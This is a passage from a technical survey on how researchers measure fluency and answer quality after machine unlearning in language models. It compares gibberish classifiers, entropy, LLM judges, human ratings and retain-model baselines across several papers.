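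The paper's own method, ViKeR, combines gradient ascent with a term that keeps the model's predictions close to those the original model makes when the photo shows somebody else. The table gives GIB for questions about the characters to be forgotten and about public figures, on tasks that remove 10% or 15% of the characters.

| Method | Forgotten, 10% | Public figures, 10% | Forgotten, 15% | Public figures, 15% |
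|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 83.7 | 87.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| NPO | 89.9 | 91.2 | 50.8 | 51.0 |
| IdkPO | 94.4 | 86.3 | 92.1 | 91.3 |
| ViKeR | 95.4 | 93.7 | 93.2 | 92.0 |

The zeros are good evidence that the classifier can detect word loops. A printed answer from gradient ascent on the 15% task repeats the word "often" over and over, and if the average rounds to 0.0, few such answers can have scored high. The study doesn't report scores for individual answers, and these results don't show how the classifier would score a well-formed sentence repeated many times.

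The 10% task raises doubt about how the classifier scores other languages. The questions are in English, but two of the four answers that Cai and colleagues print for NPO are in Korean, as are two of the four for gradient ascent. If half of all NPO's answers were in Korean and the classifier gave them a clean probability near zero, NPO's GIB score couldn't be above about 50, but it ranges from 80.9 to 91.2 across the task's four groups of questions. Either the printed answers are unrepresentative, or the classifier gives high scores to text in a language it wasn't built for.

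A switch to Korean is a fault, but it isn't always gibberish. One of the gradient-ascent answers roughly means that the person lives in New York City and is working on engineering projects. Peleg and colleagues use a judge prompt that counts mixed languages as gibberish only when they break the meaning. An English-only classifier has no class for readable text in the wrong language.

Cai and colleagues don't report GIB for the model before unlearning, which makes scores in the 80s and 90s hard to interpret. Some of their other results suggest that normal answers may not score especially high. When they increased the weight of ViKeR's second term from 0.5 to 0.9 on the 15% task, GIB for public figures fell from 92.0 to 85.8. But the answers about retained characters still overlapped with the reference answers about as much as the original model's did, with a ROUGE-L of 53.6 compared with the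 original's 50.0.

On the 10% task, Cai and colleagues also tested a version without gradient ascent, which should behave more like the original model. Its GIB for public figures was 74.2, lower than the 87.8 for plain gradient ascent. They interpret lower GIB as less coherent text. Alternatively, the original model's normal answers to these questions may also score below 90, perhaps because of their style or length. In that case, a method could raise GIB by moving away from normal behaviour. Scoring the original model's answers would help distinguish these explanations.

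High scores also don't mean that a model still answers correctly. On a second benchmark, CLEAR, NPO had a GIB of 93.3 on questions about people whom the model should still recognise, but it named only 0.8% of them correctly. In the printed samples, it gives two people the same wrong name, "Adetoun Davis".

### Checking the classifier

The classifier also produces OpenUnlearning's forget fluency score, which Dorna and colleagues combine with model utility. In a large test using models with and without the forgotten knowledge, they measured the reliability of twelve unlearning metrics for memorised knowledge and privacy, but not of forget fluency.

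GitCode's notes report 100% agreement between the classifier's outputs on two kinds of processor, in a test using eight texts. The test shows that the classifier gives nearly the same results on both processors, but it did not check whether those results were correct.

Researchers could run a more informative check on data they already have by scoring a retain model's answers alongside copies damaged in known ways. They could shuffle the words, repeat the last word fifty times, repeat a whole sentence, or damage only the text after the first 64 tokens. If the scores fall for shuffled words but not for repeated sentences or late damage, the classifier needs to be paired with a repetition rate and run on shorter pieces of text. The scores for the undamaged answers would also provide the baseline that Cai and colleagues' results lack.

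## Human ratings and language-model judges

Human raters can notice faults in an unlearned model's answers that nobody has written a formula for, such as a repeated sentence or a reply to a different question. Reading thousands of answers is slow, so many papers use a language-model judge instead, as Mekala and colleagues did for Forget Utility.

Some papers use both human and language-model ratings, including *Learn while Unlearn* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2024), which uses GPT-4 as the model judge. Its automatic test for forgetting only checks whether the model's continuation differs enough from the original on BLEU (shared n-grams) and BERTScore (similar meaning). A loop can pass this test, just as the repeated "always" did on similar scores. In the paper's example, a model unlearned with gradient ascent responds to "Who is Harry Potter?" by repeating "and I have a Harry Potter".

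### What a rating protocol has to fix

Careful readers can reach opposite verdicts on the same answer if their instructions differ. Peleg and colleagues ask whether a text is impossible to follow as language. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *ReLearn*, ask for a fluency grade from 1 to 5 that covers clarity, coherence and grammar. Chen, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Knowledge Forgetting and Refusal Learning in MLLM Unlearning*, want answers about forgotten material to acknowledge the missing knowledge rather than replace it with invented content. The table applies these three standards to the five example outputs. The entries are predictions from the instructions, not measured ratings.

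| Output | Gibberish? | Fluency grade | Admits not knowing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word loop | Yes | 1 | No |
| Sentence loop | Probably not | Anywhere from 2 to 5 | No |
| Word salad | Yes | 1 | No |
| Fluent false answer | No | 5 | No |
| Short refusal | No | 5 | Yes |

The rating also depends on what the rater can see. Without the question, a rater can tell that the false answer and the refusal are well-formed sentences but not whether they are relevant. Seeing the true answer matters most for the word loop and the false answer. Only a rater who knows the author's real name can recognise "Jad Ambro" in the word loop as a leak, and a rater who knows the father's real profession may mark down "a well-known actor" even though the sentence is fluent. A study of fluency should therefore either hide the true answer or tell raters to ignore correctness.

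The choice of scale matters most for text that repeats a whole sentence. Raters can choose a middle grade on a five-point scale, but they have to pick a side on a yes-or-no question. Xu and colleagues' instructions for human raters describe each fluency grade mainly by grammar, word choice and flow, and never mention repetition. One rater could give "Her father is a teacher. Her father is a teacher." a 5 for its grammar, and another a 2 for its flow.

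Extra raters help with borderline cases like the sentence loop. If 60% of people would call it gibberish, a single rater gives that verdict 60% of the time, a majority of three gives it 65% of the time, and a majority of fifteen gives it 79% of the time. One rater is enough for word salad because almost everyone agrees about it.

### Sorting answers into gibberish or not

Peleg and colleagues checked their judge, the open model Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, against 14 people. The participants rated answers from versions of Llama-3.2-3B that had gone through unlearning on four topics in a row: the Challenger disaster, the Salem witch trials, Steve Jobs's medical history and Britney Spears's conservatorship. They saw a question about one of these topics with one model's answer, and decided whether the answer was gibberish. They were asked to accept any readable answer, including wrong answers and refusals,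 and to reject unreadable text even if it contained the correct answer.

All 14 participants rated the same ten answers, and three participants rated each of the others. The participants were unanimous on nine of the ten shared answers and 95.9% of the rest. The language-model judge disagreed with the participants on 4 of 278 answers, or 1.4%.

An agreement rate can be misleading if nearly all the answers belong to one class. If only four of the 278 answers had been gibberish, a judge that called everything readable would also have been wrong just four times. Cohen's kappa is a measure that corrects for this. It compares the observed agreement $p_o$ with the agreement $p_e$ that would occur by chance:

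$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

A kappa of 0 means agreement is no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. In the paper's full evaluation, the judge classed an average of 53% of the five methods' answers as gibberish. If the human study had a similar mix, $p_e$ would be about 0.50 and kappa about 0.97, so the low error rate would not just be a result of one label being much more common than the other.

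The task is easy because most of the answers are either clearly damaged or clearly intact. They are at most 50 tokens long, and the damage is often severe. The result therefore doesn't show how the judge would handle a long answer that becomes garbled halfway through.

### Choosing the better of two answers

The second part of the study was about general instructions from AlpacaEval, which have nothing to do with the forgotten topics. Participants saw one answer from the original model and one from an unlearned model, in random order and without labels. They chose the better one for quality, helpfulness and fluency, with correctness counting as part of quality, or said that the two were about the same. Peleg and colleagues turn such verdicts into a score called Relative Generation Quality (RGQ):

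$$\text{RGQ} = \frac{\text{wins} + 0.5 \times \text{ties}}{\text{wins} + \text{losses} + \text{ties}}$$

A win means that the unlearned model gave the better answer, so an RGQ of 50% means that the two models are equally good.

The judge gave the unlearned models an average of 47.27%, close to the 44.09% people gave them, but its errors differed by method. It rated JensUn++, the paper's own method, which teaches refusals, lower than people did. It rated PDU, which suppresses the forgotten knowledge while limiting the damage to other answers, higher than people did. Its ratings of JensUn, an earlier refusal method, were close to people's. Because errors in opposite directions can cancel out, the averages can be close even if the judge and people rank the methods differently.

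People also disagreed with each other much more than on the first task. All three raters gave the same verdict on only 54.1% of the pairs, and none of the three pairs that all 14 participants rated got a unanimous verdict. The second result is weaker evidence of disagreement than it may seem, because a larger group is less likely to be unanimous. If each rater independently gives the most common verdict 81.5% of the time, three raters all give it 54% of the time, but 14 raters do so only 6% of the time.

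The number of options explains part of the difference between the tasks. Three people guessing at random would all agree 25% of the time on a yes-or-no question and 11% of the time with three options. The larger reason is that both answers are usually readable, so raters have to weigh an extra detail against a small mistake or a clumsy phrase. When people disagree this often, a judge can't match all of them, and some of its disagreements with the majority aren't errors.

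The judge was also inconsistent. Peleg and colleagues ran every comparison twice, swapping the order of the answers. In a run of 100 comparisons, the answer shown second won 21.5% of the time and the answer shown first won 16.5%. Excluding pairs it called a tie both times, the judge gave conflicting verdicts in 55.3% of cases.

Peleg and colleagues therefore count a win only if the judge prefers the same answer in both orders. Conflicting verdicts presumably become ties, which pulls every method's score towards 50% and makes the methods look more alike. They discarded the roughly 1.5% of judge outputs that were not a win, a loss or a tie.

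The next table shows the judge's results for the Llama models, with n-gram entropy on general instructions for comparison.

| Method | Gibberish on forget questions | RGQ on general instructions | Entropy × 100 on general instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.4% | – | 752 |
| GradDiff | 84.1% | 47.4% | 722 |
| PDU | 79.6% | 47.5% | 661 |
| JensUn | 77.2% | 38.1% | 689 |
| NPO | 25.3% | 37.5% | 600 |
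| JensUn++ | 0.0% | 48.5% | 728 |

GradDiff's answers about the forgotten topics are mostly gibberish, but its general answers are nearly as good as the original model's. NPO produces the least gibberish on those topics of the four older methods, but it has the lowest RGQ. A judge that reads only general answers would therefore rank GradDiff well above NPO and miss GradDiff's gibberish about the forgotten topics.

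The differences in RGQ between GradDiff, PDU and JensUn++ are too small to rank them. With 100 comparisons, changing one tie to a win adds half a point, and the three methods are only 1.1 points apart. If the errors in the human study also apply here, people would probably put JensUn++ further ahead of PDU than the judge does.

### Grades from 1 to 5

Xu and colleagues gave GPT-4o a question and several models' answers, and had it grade each answer from 1 to 5 on both fluency and relevance. The table shows their results for Gemma-2-2b on questions from the privacy part of KnowUnDo whose answers the model should have forgotten. The Linguistic Score is the paper's own formula, which combines perplexity with two measures of vocabulary, and higher is better.

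| Model | Perplexity | Linguistic Score | GPT-4o fluency grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 9.97 | 0.16 | 4.95 |
| Gradient ascent, held close to the original on retain data | 12.34 | 0.13 | 1.04 |
| ReLearn, which trains on vague replacement answers | 25.33 | 0.08 | 4.87 |

Both formulas score the gradient-ascent model as close to normal and better than ReLearn, but GPT-4o gives it nearly the lowest possible grade. The model's perplexity is not unusually low or high, so it would probably pass even a two-sided limit on perplexity.

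Three volunteers also graded answers without knowing which model had written them. Their average fluency grades were 1.02 for gradient ascent, 1.18 for NPO and 4.90 for ReLearn. GPT-4o's grades for the same versions of these methods on KnowUnDo were 1.01, 1.11 and 4.94. The grades agree closely, but the cases are as easy as those in Peleg and colleagues' gibberish task, because gradient ascent and NPO mostly produce loops such as "at" repeated 128 times. Xu and colleagues report only averages, so it is unclear how often the volunteers agreed with each other. The original model's average forgetting grade of 0.00 must also be a mistake or come from a different scale, because the lowest grade in the instructions is 1.

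Human raters and GPT-4o had different instructions for grading relevance. The human raters could give a 5 only to a comprehensive and precise response, while GPT-4o's prompt describes a good answer as one that acknowledges the question's main themes without necessarily being precise. ReLearn trains models to give answers that fit GPT-4o's description, such as "Fans can reach out through conventional electronic communication channels" when someone asks for an author's email address. A high relevance grade from GPT-4o therefore partly means that the method worked as intended.

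The prompt is also ambiguous about false answers. Under its instructions, a high relevance grade doesn't necessarily mean an answer is accurate, but in its worked example, an answer that lists the wrong toppings for a Margherita pizza gets the lowest relevance grade. GPT-4o is unlikely to detect an error in the occupations of a fictitious author's parents, so it would probably give the fluent false answer a high grade. It might grade that answer differently if the original model's correct answer were in the same prompt.

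### The same grades in a second paper

Cong and colleagues adopted this grading scheme for *Decouple to Forget*, so grades for the same method can be compared across papers. On TOFU's forget questions, ReLearn's fluency grade is 4.76 in the original paper and 3.87 in *Decouple to Forget*. On questions about authors the model should remember, its relevance grade is 4.72 in the original paper and 3.07 in *Decouple to Forget*.

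The two papers probably graded quite different models, since ReLearn's ROUGE-L score on the retain questions is 0.91 in the first and 0.47 in the second. The judge may therefore not be the main cause of the difference in fluency grades. Either way, readers can't treat a fluency grade as a fixed property of a method.

For the original model, gradient ascent and NPO, all twelve fluency and relevance grades on TOFU match to two decimal places in the two papers, although some of the other scores for these methods differ. Generating and grading new answers would be unlikely to produce exactly the same grades, so the later paper may have reused the earlier ones. Reusing them would be a problem if GPT-4o grades each answer relative to the others in the prompt, because a mediocre answer may get a higher grade next to two that just repeat the same words than next to two good ones.

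*Decouple to Forget* also includes a human study in which three volunteers rated 100 TOFU samples from 1 to 3. The table converts the fluency ratings from both scales to a range from 0 (the lowest possible rating) to 100 (the highest).

| Method | Forget questions, judge | Forget questions, people | Retain questions, judge | Retain questions, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 1 | 3 | 26 | 20 |
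| NPO | 6 | 7 | 70 | 19 |
| DPO | 49 | 70 | 72 | 78 |
| ReLearn | 72 | 93 | 78 | 72 |
| The paper's own method | 98 | 94 | 94 | 87 |

Human ratings and the judge's scores again agree about the loops that gradient ascent and NPO produce on forget questions, but they disagree about the better methods. People rated ReLearn and the paper's own method almost equally on these questions, while the judge's scores for them differed by 26 points. The three-point scale may explain some of the disagreement, since a rater satisfied with both answers can only give each a 3. People rated ReLearn slightly higher for relevance on the forget questions (2.90 compared with 2.86), so the paper's statement that readers consistently preferred its method is too strong.

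People and the judge disagree most about NPO on retain questions, where the judge's rating is 70 and people's is 19. This gap may not mean the judge is seriously lenient, because NPO's grades are among those that match the earlier paper. If Cong and colleagues did reuse them, the people and the judge rated different models. A fair test of the judge needs both to rate exactly the same answers, as they did in Peleg and colleagues' study.

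### Scores that combine fluency with forgetting

Some judge scores depend on what the model should do after forgetting, so they can't be read as fluency scores. Chen and colleagues worked with models that answer questions about images of fictitious people. They report two generation-quality scores, CR and Forgetfulness, both of which reach 5.00 for their method, FASD. The table gives results for Qwen3-VL-4B. The second column is a score on written answers to the forget questions, where lower means more forgotten.

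| Method | Score on written answers | CR | Forgetfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.597 | – | – |
| KL-Min | 0.587 | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| NPO | 0.522 | 0.18 | 0.28 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.451 | 0.86 | 1.06 |
| FASD | 0.000 | 5.00 | 5.00 |

KL-Min barely changed the model's answers, so they were probably still readable. Its near-zero scores must reflect a failure to forget or refuse. Gradient ascent, which is more likely to damage the text, scores higher than KL-Min. FASD trains the model to respond that the information isn't available, and its perfect scores are consistent with a readable refusal to every forget question. The fluent false answer from the five examples would probably score badly on this kind of measure, although invented facts are acceptable under Mekala and colleagues' Forget Utility.

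*What Should Remain After Forgetting?* (Cong, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses a judge to score answers to 200 TOFU prompts separately for naturalness and semantic distance. Separate scores are useful because word salad is far in meaning from any sensible answer, so only the naturalness score can be expected to reveal it.

One answer printed in the paper shows how much the choice of standard matters. The question asks which award the author Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti won and for which book, and whether a second author, Jane Morrison, has used a pseudonym. The paper's method, EASE, should make the model forget the first author and remember the second. The resulting model's answer links "Basil Mahfruz" to a Mediterranean fiction prize for a book called *Veiled Lovers in Algiers*, and is then correct about Morrison.

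This answer is clearly not gibberish under Peleg and colleagues' instructions. Mekala and colleagues' judge should fail it because the author's name has changed, and it does worse by Chen and colleagues' standard because the prize is invented. The NPO model, by contrast, declines to give information about the first author, as Chen and colleagues would want, but never answers the question about Morrison.

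### Changing the judge

Different judge models may give different grades, so a result that holds for two judges is more convincing. Cong and colleagues compared two measures for leaks of the forgotten facts, but not for fluency. Their main forgetting measure combines a check for key names and details with a small model that looks for contradictions. For the second measure, they used the language model Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct to judge whether each answer revealed the fact. The forgetting rate for the original model was 0.02 on the first measure and 0.05 on the second, and for their method 0.89 and 0.88.

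These two models are at opposite ends of the scale, so the agreement doesn't show that the judges would rank similar methods in the same order. It also provides no information about fluency, because repetitive text such as "the the the" would count as not leaking, just as a refusal does.

A judge may also rate longer answers too highly, which would especially disadvantage unlearning methods that teach short refusals. Evaluators could test for this by having the judge compare a good answer with a copy that adds a sentence containing no new information. If the longer copy wins more often than it loses, the judge is biased toward length.

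### Cost and reproducibility

People can't do all the rating because there are too many answers. Peleg and colleagues' forget questions cover four topics, each with 25 facts, three types of question per fact and 15 wordings of each question, which makes 4,500 answers for each unlearned model. With three raters per answer, a comparison of five methods would need 67,500 ratings. The gibberish part of the human study needed about 940, if the ten shared answers are included in the 278.

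A language-model judge makes the full evaluation feasible, but it takes far more compute than the automatic scores. N-gram entropy requires no model. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, the judge, has about 500 times as many parameters as the gibberish classifier, and it has to run twice on each pair of answers to compare them in both orders.

Entropy takes less compute than a judge's ratings and is sometimes good enough. When Peleg and colleagues raised NPO's learning rate in four steps, entropy on general instructions fell from 725 to 209 and RGQ, the judge-based score, fell from 44.9% to 9.4%. Both measures ranked the four models in the same order. Length could explain part of this agreement, since shorter answers have lower entropy and a judge may rate them lower.

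Comparing methods by entropy can be badly misleading. At one setting, RMU had an entropy of 566 and an RGQ of 3.6%. SatImp, which adjusts how strongly each token counts in training, had nearly the same entropy at one of its settings, 563, but an RGQ of 37.2%. The judge's scores are more believable here, because RMU's accuracy on the MMLU knowledge test had fallen to 23.5%, about the level of guessing, while SatImp's was 58.6%.

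Automatic scores are easier to reproduce than a judge's grades. Anyone with the saved answers and the same tokenizer can recompute n-gram entropy exactly. To reproduce a judge's grades, they also need the prompt, the order of the answers, the decoding settings and the same version of the model. Researchers can keep a copy of an open judge such as Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, but OpenAI can change or withdraw GPT-4o. If a paper publishes its models' answers along with the grades, others can at least grade the same text again with a newer judge.

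Human ratings are most useful for the answers a language-model judge is most likely to get wrong. A random sample of forget answers may consist mostly of word loops and clean refusals, which the judge already handles well. Sentence loops, answers that break down partway through, and pairs whose verdict changed when the two answers were swapped are much harder for it. Because these cases are chosen for their difficulty, the judge's error rate on them should not be applied to the whole evaluation.

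## Fluent answers that are false, off topic or harmful

Fluency metrics give a false sentence about the same score as an equally well-written true one. One of the five examples is a fluent false answer: "Her father was a well-known actor, and her mother was a military officer." Replacing "well-known actor" with the father's real profession, "civil engineer", doesn't change the number of tokens or the pattern of repeats, so the n-gram entropy is still 3.69 bits and the repetition rate is still 0. Perplexity may shift slightly, because a reference model may assign the two professions different probabilities. If the false profession is half as probable as the true one, the false version of this 15-token answer has a perplexity only about 5% higher. If the false profession is more probable, the false answer gets the better score. The gibberish classifier should label both versions clean.

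None of these measures could do better, because none of them receives the true answer.

| Measure | Receives the question? | Receives the true answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Reference-model perplexity | Sometimes | No |
| N-gram entropy and repetition rate | No | No |
| Gibberish classifier | No | No |
| Fluency rating by a person or a judge | Usually | Usually not |

For the same reason, fluency metrics can miss an answer about the wrong person. If the question is about Hsiao Yun-Hwa and the answer begins "Hsiao Yun-Mei's father", n-gram counts don't change. Perplexity can rise, but only if the reference model is also given the question. If the model then assigns a probability of 0.95 to the end of the correct name and 0.001 to the end of the wrong one, the perplexity of a ten-token answer roughly doubles, for example from 12 to 24. That is still within the illustrative limits of 4 and 40 used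 earlier. Measures that score only the answer also can't detect that "She was very inclined to dance" is off topic when the question is about volleyball.

False answers about real people can be harmful. Peleg and colleagues asked their unlearned models about a widely reported 2007 incident involving the singer Britney Spears. The correct answer is "Shaving her head". The NPO model instead named a sexual scandal in three words, and the GradDiff model's answer included allegations of a serious crime. Peleg and colleagues call such outputs harmful hallucinations. The correct answer and the NPO model's answer each consist of three different words, so both have an n-gram entropy of 0.33 bits. The NPO answer should also pass the paper's gibberish check, because it is readable. TOFU can't reveal this kind of harm because its questions are about fictional authors.

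Models also give false answers to questions they should still answer correctly. After training on a simpler dataset about the Challenger disaster, the NPO model dated the shuttle's first flight to 1981 instead of 1983 and said the shuttle was named after a children's novel by Jules Verne. Another model, unlearned with PDU, said the shuttle had never existed. These answers are clearly failures; researchers disagree only about invented answers on the topic the model was supposed to forget.

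### What an unlearned model should say

The table summarises three positions on answers about a forgotten topic.

| Answer | Yao and colleagues | Mekala and colleagues | Peleg and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonsense | Acceptable if no good examples are available | Failure | Failure |
| Plausible invention | Worse than no answer | Acceptable | Failure |
| Readable refusal | Acceptable, but needs an example to train on | Acceptable | The goal |

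Yao and colleagues assume that a developer has examples of bad answers but little computing power and no budget to pay people to write good ones. They argue that such a developer should prioritize stopping the bad answers, because one can destroy a user's trust even after hundreds of good ones. They also object to an earlier method that could leave a model describing Harry Potter as an actor, writer or director. *BLADE* (2026) defends nonsensical answers on similar grounds, arguing that they make it obvious the knowledge is missing, whereas a plausible wrong answer may mislead people.

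The assumption that no good answer is available is weak, because one fixed refusal can serve for every question. When Yao and colleagues trained a model on such a refusal, it gave harmful answers as rarely as after plain gradient ascent. They and *BLADE* also suggest replacing nonsense with a standard reply after the model generates it. This requires a program that recognises nonsense, and such a program wouldn't catch a fluent false answer. Anyone who runs the model on their own computer could also skip this step.

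Mekala and colleagues use a different standard, the retain model. They expect an unlearned model to give a sensible reply, even an invented one, because the retain model would. *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth* (Cho, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence for this premise. It lists a retain model's ten most probable answers about the profession of Hsiao Yun-Hwa's father, including videographer, dermatologist in Taipei, massage therapist and accountant. The ten answers have a combined probability of about 72%, converted from the published log probabilities. None of them is "civil engineer" or a refusal.

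The strongest objection is that a retain model's behaviour may be undesirable. In *A Closer Look at Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4o to check a retain model's answers to TOFU's forget questions, and GPT-4o classified 74% of them as hallucinations. They warn that other people may believe and spread such answers, which could force the person who requested the removal to reveal the truth to correct them. That person also couldn't tell whether a false answer came from unlearning or from the model's ordinary limitations, which could lead to lawsuits.

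Mekala and colleagues' remedy for the risk of misinformation is to train the model on several invented answers per question, so that it isn't confident in any of them, and then to filter out uncertain answers. The model's average confidence in its answers to forget prompts was 0.99 before unlearning, 0.87 after training with one invented answer per question, 0.78 with five and 0.65 with ten. With five, the default, the model is still fairly confident. A filter strict enough to block most of these answers might also block many correct ones on other subjects.

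It is also uncertain whether a model without the knowledge would invent an answer. TOFU's retain models were fine-tuned on thousands of questions that are all answered, which probably encourages them to guess. Peleg and colleagues asked ordinary models about things that don't exist or that nobody could know, such as the currency of "Thalvoria". Llama typically replied "I am unable to verify this information", and the researchers used this refusal, with "Unfortunately" in front, as the training target for JensUn++. Whether an uninformed model normally refuses therefore depends on its training.

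Peleg and colleagues want refusals because they consider uncontrolled output, whether gibberish or harmful invention, ethically and legally unacceptable. A low gibberish rate doesn't show that a model refuses. On Ministral 3B, only 12.8% of the NPO model's answers to forget questions were gibberish, compared with 58% to 94% for the three other older methods, but the readable 87% can include leaks and inventions as well as refusals. On Llama, for example, when asked who had advised Steve Jobs on his cancer treatment, the NPO model gave two wrong names.

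A drawback of this approach is that refusals can spread to other topics. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025), which introduced JensUn, tested 400 questions close to the forgotten topics, each in ten wordings. The model refused or got stuck repeating part of a refusal in 4.2% of its answers. The rate was 0.5% for questions about space missions but 9.0% for those related to the Cod Wars, a fishing dispute.

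Other refusal methods do far worse. Yuan and colleagues made Llama 3 forget 20 real people, then measured its utility on questions about 20 others. The original model scored 0.61, and three methods that teach refusals scored 0.00. The score is a harmonic mean, so one measure near zero can pull it down to 0.00, but they also attribute the result to excessive ignorance about the other people. Their own refusal method, which explicitly protects the original answers to questions the model should still answer, scored 0.53.

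A refusal can also be misleading because, as Chen and colleagues point out, it may conceal knowledge that is still intact. When Peleg and colleagues further trained their three refusal-trained models on retain data alone, the models produced between 11% and 23% of the forgotten facts.

*Unlearners Can Lie* (2026) tests whether a model picks "I don't know" for its meaning. It offers the phrase as an option in a multiple-choice question, then replaces it with an irrelevant sentence, such as "I like the weather in California". A model that still picks that option wasn't choosing "I don't know" for its meaning.

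For real people, the case for refusal is the strongest of the three. An invented accusation can hurt the person unlearning should protect, while researchers can measure excessive refusals on retain questions and train against them. The retain model remains the more natural standard for testing whether the influence of some data is gone, even when its answers are false. Researchers should state which aim they have before interpreting a readable answer as a success.

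### Comparing an answer with the question and the truth

Relevance and consistency checks compare the answer with the question. A judge such as the one used for Forget Utility can reject a changed name or a reply about dancing, but it accepts invented facts by design. The accusation about Spears might also pass, because it is about the right person and gives the kind of information the question asks for. A simple program could check whether the names in the question and answer match, but not if the answer used only "she".

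Detecting a false answer requires the truth, or at least a reference answer. Yuan and colleagues use natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one text implies another. A pretrained model compares the output with the true answer and chooses between entailment (the output implies the true answer), contradiction and neutral. The entailment score is the share of outputs labelled as entailment:

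$$\text{ES} = \frac{\text{number of outputs labelled ``entailment''}}{\text{number of outputs}}$$

It should be high on the retain set and low on the forget set. The next table shows the predicted labels for answers to the question about the occupations of Hsiao Yun-Hwa's parents.

| Answer | Likely label | Effect on the entailment score |
|---|---|---|
| Her father is a civil engineer, and her mother is unemployed. | Entailment | Raises it |
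| Her father was a well-known actor, and her mother was a military officer. | Contradiction | Lowers it |
| Her father was a civil engineer, and her mother was a military officer. | Contradiction | Lowers it, despite the leak |
| I don't have the answer to that question. | Neutral | Lowers it |
| She was very inclined to dance. | Neutral | Lowers it |
| Word salad | Hard to predict | Usually lowers it |

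On the forget set, a low entailment score doesn't distinguish a refusal from a false answer or from nonsense. *R-TOFU* (2025), a version of TOFU for models that write out their reasoning, treats a low score on forget answers as effective unlearning, but also describes low scores as a sign of hallucinated or incorrect outputs. The same answer can fit both descriptions. Reporting the share of contradictions separately would help, since false answers should mostly count as contradictions and refusals should not. It still wouldn't show how harmful a false answer is or whether it is partly true.

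Yuan and colleagues also measure cosine similarity on the retain set. A small model converts the outputs from before and after unlearning into vectors $e_{\text{before}}$ and $e_{\text{after}}$ that represent their meaning, and the score is the cosine of the angle between them, with negative values set to zero:

$$\text{CS} = \max\big(0,\ \cos(e_{\text{before}}, e_{\text{after}})\big)$$

In one of their examples, the question is how many novels an author named Yevgeny Grimkov has published, and the true answer is nine. The unlearned model answered "five" and added a list of titles, some of them twice. Seven of the eight words in the reference answer still appear in the right order, so ROUGE-L recall is 0.88. The extra titles lower the cosine similarity, which *Attention Smoothing Is All You Need For Unlearning* (2026) uses to detect irrelevant or invented additions. Without the titles, changing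 "nine" to "five" might barely change the embedding, but an entailment model should detect the wrong number. Cosine similarity is also higher when the unlearned model repeats the original model's mistakes.

Leakage checks test for the forgotten content, and fluent invented text can make them overstate or understate leakage. Yao and colleagues counted a continuation of a Harry Potter passage as a leak if it shared enough n-grams with the book. When they gave OPT-1.3B extra training on other books instead of unlearning, its leak rate rose from 15% to 78%. They attribute the increase to text that was related to Harry Potter but was "pure hallucinations".

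Their hallucination rate has the opposite problem. It counts an answer as hallucinated only if the answer is at least 10% more similar to a recorded false answer than to the correct one. Gradient ascent reduced OPT-1.3B's rate from 58.5% to 11%, but only 1.5% of the tokens in its output were unique, so most of the drop probably came from repetitive text. The metric would also miss an invented answer that resembles neither recorded answer.

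*REDaCT* (2026) avoids some of this confusion by reporting hallucination, refusal and collapse as separate rates on *R-TOFU*. Its own method and an older one, R²MU, both score perfectly on forgetting the answers, but REDaCT refused every forget question, while R²MU's reasoning collapsed on 95% to 100% of them. For some other methods, more than 92% of the answers that didn't leak contained invented content. The rates still give equal weight to a wrong profession and a false accusation, so someone has to read at least some of the invented answers.

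### Comparing a model with the retain model

Cho and colleagues object to comparing models on prewritten answers. In one of their TOFU experiments, gradient ascent greatly improved forget quality, though not enough to pass the test, while the model still recited the original answers word for word. Their alternative, FADE, compares what the two models actually generate. If $r$ is the retain model's distribution over answers $y$ to a question $x$, and $u$ is the unlearned model's:

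$$\text{FADE} = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim r}\left[\log\frac{r(y \mid x)}{u(y \mid x)}\right] + \mathbb{E}_{y \sim u}\left[\log\frac{u(y \mid x)}{r(y \mid x)}\right]$$

The left part is large when the unlearned model can't produce the retain model's answers. The right part is large when it produces answers that the retain model wouldn't. Suppose the retain model outputs "dermatologist" half the time and "photographer" half the time. An unlearned model with the same split scores 0, and one with a 90–10 split scores 0.88. Cho and colleagues estimate each part from 100 sampled answers per question.

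Retain models trained with different random seeds also differ somewhat. One gives the "professional videographer" answer a probability of about 30%, another 6% and a third 0.2%. The practical target is therefore the FADE between such models. None of the five unlearning methods that Cho and colleagues tested on TOFU came close to it. DPO, used here to teach refusals, and NPO often levelled off far above the target, while gradient ascent and GradDiff moved further away as unlearning continued.

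FADE can detect both loops and unusual false answers, but a high score doesn't show what is wrong. The table shows how unlikely each model is to give some of the unlearned models' answers about Hsiao Yun-Hwa's father, measured as negative log probabilities in nats. The last column shows how much each answer would add to the right part of FADE if the model always gave it.

| Answer | Unlearned model | Retain model | Difference |
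|---|---|---|---|
| "the the the", repeated | 20.4 | 89.0 | 68.6 |
| My understanding doesn't cover that subject. | 9.9 | 72.0 | 62.1 |
| The father of Hsiao Yun-Hwa is a civil engineer. | 12.2 | 45.8 | 33.6 |

By this measure, the refusal scores nearly as badly as the loop, and the answer that reveals the forgotten fact scores best of the three. Wording also affects the scores, since the retain model's usual answers begin "Hsiao Yun-Hwa's father is". The exact values should be treated with some caution. For example, the gradient-ascent model gave the same loop of "narratives" in all 100 trials, but its published value of 100.5 would make that loop almost impossible to generate even once.

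FADE also requires a retain model and inherits that model's faults. If the retain model tends to generate false claims of scandal about a singer, the unlearned model has to generate them equally often to get a perfect score.

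## How prompts, decoding and averaging change the result

The same unlearned model can get a good or a bad fluency score depending on the prompts, the decoding method, and how the scores of individual answers are combined.

### Which prompts the model answers

Peleg and colleagues found that a Llama model can write gibberish about the forgotten topics while its general answers stay nearly normal. The table shows the same comparison for Ministral 3B, using n-gram entropy and the judge-based RGQ score for AlpacaEval's general instructions.

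| Method | Gibberish on forget questions | Entropy × 100 on general instructions | RGQ on general instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.2% | 801 | – |
| GradDiff | 94.1% | 749 | 44.9% |
| JensUn | 73.2% | 642 | 40.3% |
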